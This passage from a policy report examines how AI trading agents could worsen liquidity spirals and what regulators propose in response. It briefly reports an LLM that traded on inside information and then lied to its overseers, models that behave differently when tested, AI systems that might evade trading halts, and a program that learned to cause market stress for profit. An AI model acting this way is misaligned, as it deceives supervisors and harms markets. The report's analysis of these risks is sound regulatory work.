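Most of these experiments test whether traders act alike, but a liquidity spiral also requires losses that force somebody to sell. Suppose LLM traders believe a false story and push a share down by 4%. If nobody has borrowed to buy it, the fall may end there. If leveraged funds own the share, the fall grows to 8% with a feedback factor of 0.5 and to 20% with a factor of 0.8.

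*CrashGym* (2026), a simulator built to test LLM agents in market crashes, has most of the missing parts. A large scheduled sale starts the crash. Margin checks can then force traders to sell, and the market maker can offer to trade smaller amounts as prices fall. *CrashGym* can run with either mechanism or both, which makes it possible to measure what each contributes. But the market maker never widens its spread or leaves completely, so the simulator cannot reproduce the moments in the Flash Crash when some shares had almost no real buyers.

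| Study | Borrowing | Forced or automatic sales | Market makers that can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues | No | No | No, the spread is always 0.5% |
| Hansen and Lee | No | No | No |
| Ouyang and Sui | No | No | No market maker |
| *Ex Machina* | No | Yes, when investors leave the fund | No market maker |
| Fu and colleagues | Yes | Yes, at fixed discounts | No market maker |
| Kohli | No | Yes, after losses or a rise in volatility | No, but sales lower prices more when volatility is high |
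| *CrashGym* | Yes | Yes | Partly |

The bank and loan games fairly closely resemble a liquidity spiral, since early withdrawals force sales that weaken the bank for everyone who stays. But the discount on those sales is fixed, so one bank's sales cannot lower the value of another's assets. In August 2007 and September 2022, much of the damage occurred because some investors' sales lowered the value of assets that others held.

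*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) tests safeguards in a simulated market that runs for one hour in one-second steps. Without AI agents, a sale of 220,000 shares over five minutes pushes the price down by 9.2% before it recovers, which gives researchers a baseline for checking whether adding the agents deepens the fall. The safeguards include limits on each agent's position and losses, a ten-minute freeze on new orders after a sudden fall, and price bands like those on US exchanges.

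The BIS, the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank are also building a simulated market, in *Project Logos* (2026). They will compare LLM portfolio managers with managers that follow fixed rules, to learn how LLMs interpret information and divide money among investments. According to the project's poster, they also want to find out what makes the managers' decisions similar, whether this similarity amplifies trouble under stress, and which interventions change the managers' behavior. They plan a working prototype and a report. BIS listed the project as ongoing on June 4, 2026, with no results yet. The published plans cover market stress but do not mention borrowing, margin calls or market makers that withdraw, and the simulation would need all three to reproduce a full spiral.

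## 2024–2026: How regulators plan to watch and stop AI-driven markets

People may be unable to follow a liquidity spiral because it moves too fast for them to react, is too complex to explain in time, or involves more firms and countries than any one authority can monitor. AI could worsen all three problems, though each can occur without it.

### Too fast, too complex or too spread out

The existing tools for slowing markets, such as price bands, order limits and circuit breakers, act automatically before anybody knows the cause of the problem, as the five-second pause did in May 2010. They stop trades but leave debts in place, and each covers only some markets. Slower selling also helps. In July 2026, the Bank of England reported that hedge funds had sold about twice as many gilts after war broke out in the Middle East that year as pension funds and insurers had sold before the 2022 rescue.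 The market kept working, probably in large part because the hedge funds' sales were spread over a month, while the 2022 sales took a week.

Complex market events can be hard to explain even when investigators have plenty of time. US agencies needed almost five months to publish their full findings on the Flash Crash, and nine months after the Treasury market's swings of October 2014 they had found no single cause. Detailed trading records help mostly after a crisis. Before one, firms can test their programs and keep them simple. *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024) describes a compromise that some firms already used, in which a neural network looks for trading signals and a more predictable program trades on them. Software that explains a network's decisions is less reliable, because one simple explanation can fit several networks that differ in subtle ways.

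The British pension fund crisis of September 2022 was slow enough to follow and the rules behind it were simple, yet the Bank of England relied on fund managers to tell it how large the coming sales might be. The best existing tool for this problem is a joint exercise such as the Bank's system-wide exploratory scenario. The Bank describes a shock, and firms say how they would respond. The Bank then tells them how the market would look after everyone's responses and asks again. This can reveal a dangerous combination of plans in advance, but it cannot track a crisis as it happens.

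### What officials have said

In April 2025, the Bank of England said in *Financial Stability in Focus* that firms' own risk management and existing regulation should help contain the risks of AI in banks' and insurers' main decisions. That October, Jonathan Hall told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time. Les Commons's article *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* quotes him as saying that the job was to monitor, look for risks nobody had thought of, and "respond if needed".

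The Committee then accused the Bank of taking a "wait and see" approach. It wanted AI-specific stress tests, and it wanted the finance ministry to name the major AI and cloud companies as critical third parties by the end of 2026, which would let regulators oversee the services these companies sell to financial firms. Deputy governor Sarah Breeden rejected the charge on April 1 in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026). She listed scenario analysis, simulations of herding and regular meetings with firms, and said that the Bank kept its technology-neutral rules under review. Most of this was still monitoring and research, and the disagreement was mainly about whether it was enough.

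The ministry had not yet named any company, although the rules for critical third parties had been ready since November 2024. Bruce reports for Reuters that the Committee's chair, Meg Hillier, was "perplexed at the apparent inertia". A minister said the first decisions would come in 2026.

By June, the Bank was raising more drastic options. In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) said that relying on a "human in the loop" for every action an agent takes was unlikely to be realistic. She asked, as a question for research, whether markets might need something like circuit breakers or kill switches to limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. In its July stability report, the Bank asked but did not answer whether regulators had the information and the means to contain harmful collective behavior.

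Other officials had also begun to doubt that human approval was the right safeguard. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported that executives at the Bank and the Financial Stability Board (FSB) put more weight on overall accountability. The Citigroup error of 2022 supports their doubts, since a person was in the loop and overrode 646 warnings. Firms also have a reason to remove human approval, because they can then trade faster than their rivals. But making managers accountable only gives them a reason to be careful beforehand, and does not stop a sale already under way.

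In November 2026, the Bank judged that agents were still used only to a limited extent in systemically important functions, according to *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (Business Quarter, 2026). It wanted safeguards to develop as agents gained authority. It also warned that agents could move deposits and investments faster and leave less time to respond, even if every agent did what its owner intended. The traders in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) expected little change soon, though they have an obvious interest in thinking so.

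In October, the FSB published 12 sound practices for financial firms, covering management oversight, model governance, testing and incident handling (Lai, 2026, *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption*). A firm could follow all of them and still sell at the same time as everyone else. Andrew Bailey, who chairs the FSB, had written to G20 governments in August that many countries lacked procedures for managing the most advanced AI models. His letter was chiefly about cyberattacks, high share prices and rising leverage (Randall, 2026, *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets*).

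Britain's FCA has concentrated on AI agents that serve consumers. Albu (2026) reported in November, in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, that its main concern is agents that move money, borrow or invest at speed and scale. Firms must work out which of these activities need authorization. In the United States, the brokers' self-regulatory body, FINRA, has warned its members about poor data, biased models and AI-written messages to clients. In this work, both regulators are mainly trying to protect customers rather than prevent a market-wide spiral. The US market access rule and the EU's standard for algorithmic trading apply to an AI agent's orders as they do to any other program's, but both are older than today's agents.

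### Seven proposals

Danielsson and Uthemann, who built the run-or-stay model, want authorities to go much further. The table combines their proposals with ideas from Hall and Breeden and the suggestion that regulators require firms to use different models.

| Proposal | What it could catch | Data it needs | Legal power it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorities' own AI | Debts and similar positions building up across firms | Frequent records of holdings and borrowing | To collect them from funds as well as banks |
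| AI-to-AI links | Sales that firms would make in response to one another | Holdings, and answers from firms' decision software | To demand answers, including from foreign firms |
| Simulated copy of the financial system | Weak points before a crisis | The same records, plus past behavior under stress | To combine several authorities' data |
| Automatic lending | Sales by sound firms that are short of cash | Live prices, lists of borrowers and collateral | To lend without a new decision each time |
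| Public goals in agents' objectives | Programs that profit from making stress worse | Training records and test results | To set or inspect what firms reward |
| Required diversity | Many firms making the same mistake | The models and selling rules each firm uses | To refuse a sound model because too many firms use it |
| Kill switch for agents | A fault in a widely used model | A label on each order naming the model behind it | To stop trading on many exchanges at once |

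### Watching markets with AI

Danielsson and Uthemann complain that supervisors still rely on long PDF reports, database dumps and conversations with bank staff. These sources reveal little about how firms would react to a new rule or a rescue. Davis (2026) reports in *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision* that some agencies already use AI to monitor firms' exposures and communications. The Bank of England uses AI to help forecast economic growth and bank distress, and is exploring LLMs that would extract data from supervisors' documents and answer questions about them.

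An early-warning program could raise mostly false alarms because crises are rare. Suppose that one trading day in 1,000 is dangerous, and that the program raises an alarm on 90% of dangerous days and 1% of safe ones. In 1,000 days it would raise about 11 alarms, and only about one would be correct. Supervisors could investigate 11 alarms in four years, but halting trading or lending money after each one would do a lot of harm.

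The authorities would probably buy such systems from private companies instead of building them, and might choose the same suppliers as the banks. Danielsson and Uthemann also suggest federated learning, in which each firm trains a model on its own confidential data and sends only the adjusted weights to the authority, which combines them into one model. They expect this to limit the private sector's advantage in speed. But if firms then traded with the combined model, it could add to the monoculture that Danielsson and Uthemann warn about.

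They also want a registry in which firms list the AI systems they use for critical functions. This would be one of the easiest proposals to carry out. The registry could show, for example, that 40 banks use the same model to manage cash, but not how those systems would behave during market stress.

### Asking firms' software what it would do

Direct links between the authority's AI and the firms' AI would turn the Bank's joint exercise into something close to a live tool:

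1. The authority's system describes a shock or a planned rescue.
2. Each firm's system replies with what it would buy or sell.
3. The authority adds up the replies and estimates the new prices.
4. It sends these prices back and repeats the process until the replies stop changing.

An exercise with people can run only a few rounds of responses, so it would underestimate the most dangerous spirals by the widest margin. If a shock lowers prices by 4% before anybody reacts, and the feedback factor is 0.5 (each round's fall is half the previous one), two rounds bring the estimated fall to 7%, close to the final 8%. With a factor of 0.8, two rounds give 9.8%, less than half of the final 20%.

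The questions could leak the central bank's plans. If it asked firms how they would respond to gilt purchases on Wednesday, their software would have a reason to buy gilts before then. The central bank could hide the real question among many false ones, but firms would then have less reason to take any of them seriously.

Firms' systems might also give false answers. Danielsson and Uthemann cite an experiment by Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues, who told an LLM to obey securities law and maximize profits. When given inside information, the LLM illegally traded on it and then lied to its overseers. Regulators could compare past answers with actual trades, but trades on ordinary days would provide little evidence of whether answers about a crisis are true.

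### Simulated copies of the financial system

Breeden has suggested a "digital twin", a simulation of the financial system in which authorities could watch firms interact. They could test thousands of shocks in it and see which firms' sales would do the most damage. Project Logos is a small step in this direction.

The twin's forecasts would be least reliable near the point where a spiral stops dying out. A 1% shock grows to 5% if the feedback factor is 0.8 and to 10% if it is 0.9, so an error of 0.1 here doubles the forecast. Such an error is easy to make when several large funds report late or not at all. The twin would also need to predict what politicians and central bankers will do. Danielsson and Uthemann doubt that any program can learn this from past data, because the people in office change and don't know what they will do in situations they have never faced.

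Testing firms' actual trading programs inside the twin would avoid some guesswork, but neural networks can react abruptly to small changes. Hall cites a network that recognized a picture of a panda, then labeled it a gibbon with high confidence after researchers changed the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. A trading program might similarly switch from buying to heavy selling after a tiny change in prices. Tests at falls of 5%, 10% and 20% could miss this, so Hall wants testers to search deliberately for prices that make a program misbehave. Breeden notes that some AI models behave differently when tested, so even this search may not be enough.

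### Lending without waiting for a decision

In September 2022, five days passed between the first concerns about pension funds and the Bank of England's first purchases. Danielsson and Uthemann propose lending facilities that would open automatically, for example after prices fall by a set amount.

Such a facility might do the most good by discouraging sales before it ever has to open. Suppose AI investors could sell a bond at 98 and, if enough others sold too, buy it back at 85. If they know the central bank will stop the fall at 93, they can gain at most 5 instead of 13, and the sale may no longer be worth the risk.

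The same promise would encourage borrowing, a drawback that Danielsson and Uthemann do not discuss. A fund might have 10 of its own money and be willing to lose 80% of it in a crisis. Without a facility, the fund expects prices to fall by up to 10%.

| | No facility | Facility expected to stop the fall at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Leverage the fund chooses | 8 | 16 |
| Assets | 80 | 160 |
| Loss in the worst fall it expects | 8 | 8 |
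| Fall that would wipe it out | 12.5% | 6.25% |
| Feedback factor, at a price impact of 0.05% per unit | 0.28 | 1.2 |

The fund believes it is taking no more risk than before, but its feedback factor has risen above one. If the facility opened late, or the fund turned out not to qualify, a smaller shock would now start a larger spiral. The central bank could discourage this extra risk-taking by charging a high interest rate, lending much less than the collateral is worth, or excluding funds above a leverage limit. Each condition would also make the facility less reassuring to investors deciding whether to run.

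Traders could game a published trigger. Suppose a central bank promises to buy a bond whenever its price falls to $95, and its purchases usually lift the price to $98. A trader owns 10 million of these bonds, and the price is $96. The trader sells 500,000 of them at an average of $95.50, which pushes the price down to $95 and triggers the purchases. The trader loses $250,000 on the sale compared with the starting price, but the remaining 9.5 million bonds gain $19 million. Lending to bondholders would be harder to exploit than buying bonds because it doesn't raise the price as directly. A secret trigger would also be harder to exploit, but investors can't rely on a rescue if they don't know when it will come.

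An automated rescue facility would also be another program reacting to the others. A facility tied to the VIX, for example, might have opened on August 5, 2024, partly because market makers had widened their quotes. Firms' software could then have treated the opening as a sign of crisis and sold assets the facility did not cover.

A limited facility could itself cause a run. If it had $50 billion to lend and firms might need $80 billion, each firm would have a reason to borrow before the money ran out. An unlimited facility would avoid this, but could leave taxpayers with large losses if prices had fallen for a good reason. Officials could keep the right to close the facility in that case, but investors would then have to guess whether officials would do so.

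### Putting public goals into the program

Firms choose what their trading programs are trained to maximize, so regulators could ask firms to include more than profit. In the earlier example of a program that learned to cause market stress, heavy selling raised the chance of stress by 19 percentage points and the program's expected profit by $1.61. A penalty of 10 cents per percentage point would total $1.90, more than the profit added by heavy selling.

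Applying the penalty would require estimating how much each sale raised the chance of stress, which depends on what other firms hold. A competitor that trained its program without the penalty would also earn more. Firms would therefore be unlikely to adopt it unless a regulator required all of them to.

Hall's version uses existing rules. The AI company Anthropic reported in 2022 that training a network to respect a written "constitution" made it less likely to cause harm. Hall suggested that regulators or exchanges could require trading programs to learn their rule books in the same way, though he was unsure this was necessary, since managers must already ensure that their algorithms comply. Managers would also have to repeat the training, because networks can forget it, and test whether the program follows the rules or only avoids getting caught.

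A program that had learned every trading rule might avoid manipulating prices or colluding. It would still sell to meet a margin call or stay within a VaR limit, because selling for either reason is legal. Most forced selling since 1987 has been of this kind.

### Making models differ

Regulators could limit how many firms use one model, or require large firms to keep a second model from another supplier. Hall expects diversity to decline without a measure like this, although AI might increase it at first. Once traders agree on the best kind of model, nobody earns more by paying for a different one. He compares this to the 1990s, when banks and funds hired mathematicians to copy the trades that later ruined LTCM.

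A limit on suppliers would contain a fault in one company's model, but work by Ross and colleagues and by Kohli suggests it might do little about ordinary herding. Varying the selling rules helped far more in Kohli's simulation, so regulators who want diversity should probably start there. They would still have to explain to a bank why it must sell earlier than its competitors, and someone would have to take responsibility for the losses if the required model or limit proved worse.

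### Switching off the agents

A market-wide kill switch would work best against a clear fault, such as an update that made one supplier's model misread every price. The authority would need to know which orders came from that model and be able to block them on every exchange. If agents were reacting sensibly to bad news, switching them off could deepen the fall in prices. Suppose agents account for half the selling and 60% of the waiting buy orders. Stopping them would halve the selling but leave only 40% of the buy orders, so a 4% fall would become a 5% fall (4% × 0.5 ÷ 0.4).

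Members of a panel that advises the Bank of England and the FCA raised another danger, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026). A switch that shut down a faulty system might also block payments across the financial system. Some firms would then miss margin calls because their money could not move, and their lenders might sell the collateral.

Danielsson and Uthemann add that AI systems might learn to anticipate halts and get around them, for example by moving trades to markets the halts do not cover. Many people blamed the Chinese market closures of January 2016 on ordinary traders anticipating halts in a similar way. Existing halts did no apparent harm in March 2020, but that is weak evidence of how they would affect programs trained against them in simulation.

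### Would the existing rules be enough?

There is a reasonable case for adding no rules about AI. Order-size limits, software-testing requirements and kill switches at individual firms work the same way whether a formula or an LLM produced the order. Knight Capital and Citigroup lost control because they had not connected or set their limits properly, and a law on AI would not have fixed that. Hall also argues that a manager who chooses a complex model over a simple one is responsible for whatever difference the complexity makes. A rule that named a particular technology could also soon be out of date.

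The Bank's July 2026 report provides some of the best evidence for this view. It attributed the gilt market's resilience that spring partly to the stronger finances of LDI funds and money market funds. The leverage rules and cash buffers behind this improvement apply whether people or machines make the decisions. Support from industry is less persuasive. Breeden's April letter says many consultation respondents saw no regulatory barriers to adopting AI safely, but this shows only that the rules do not get in firms' way.

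Some members of the advisory panel questioned whether AI posed different risks from earlier algorithmic trading. Others answered that the same AI system can respond differently to the same input and can operate on a larger scale. Breeden said in June that regulators had not designed the existing rules with autonomous agents in mind, and that they must keep asking whether those rules are sufficient.

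The largest gap in the existing rules is that each manager is responsible only for their own firm, so nobody is responsible for what the firms do together. Closing this gap may not require a law on AI, because a requirement for leveraged funds to report their positions and debts every day would cover a fund that follows a VaR formula as well as one that follows an LLM. AI-specific rules are easier to justify when the problem is specific to AI. Examples include requirements to record which model produced an order or to test whether a program deceives its supervisors.
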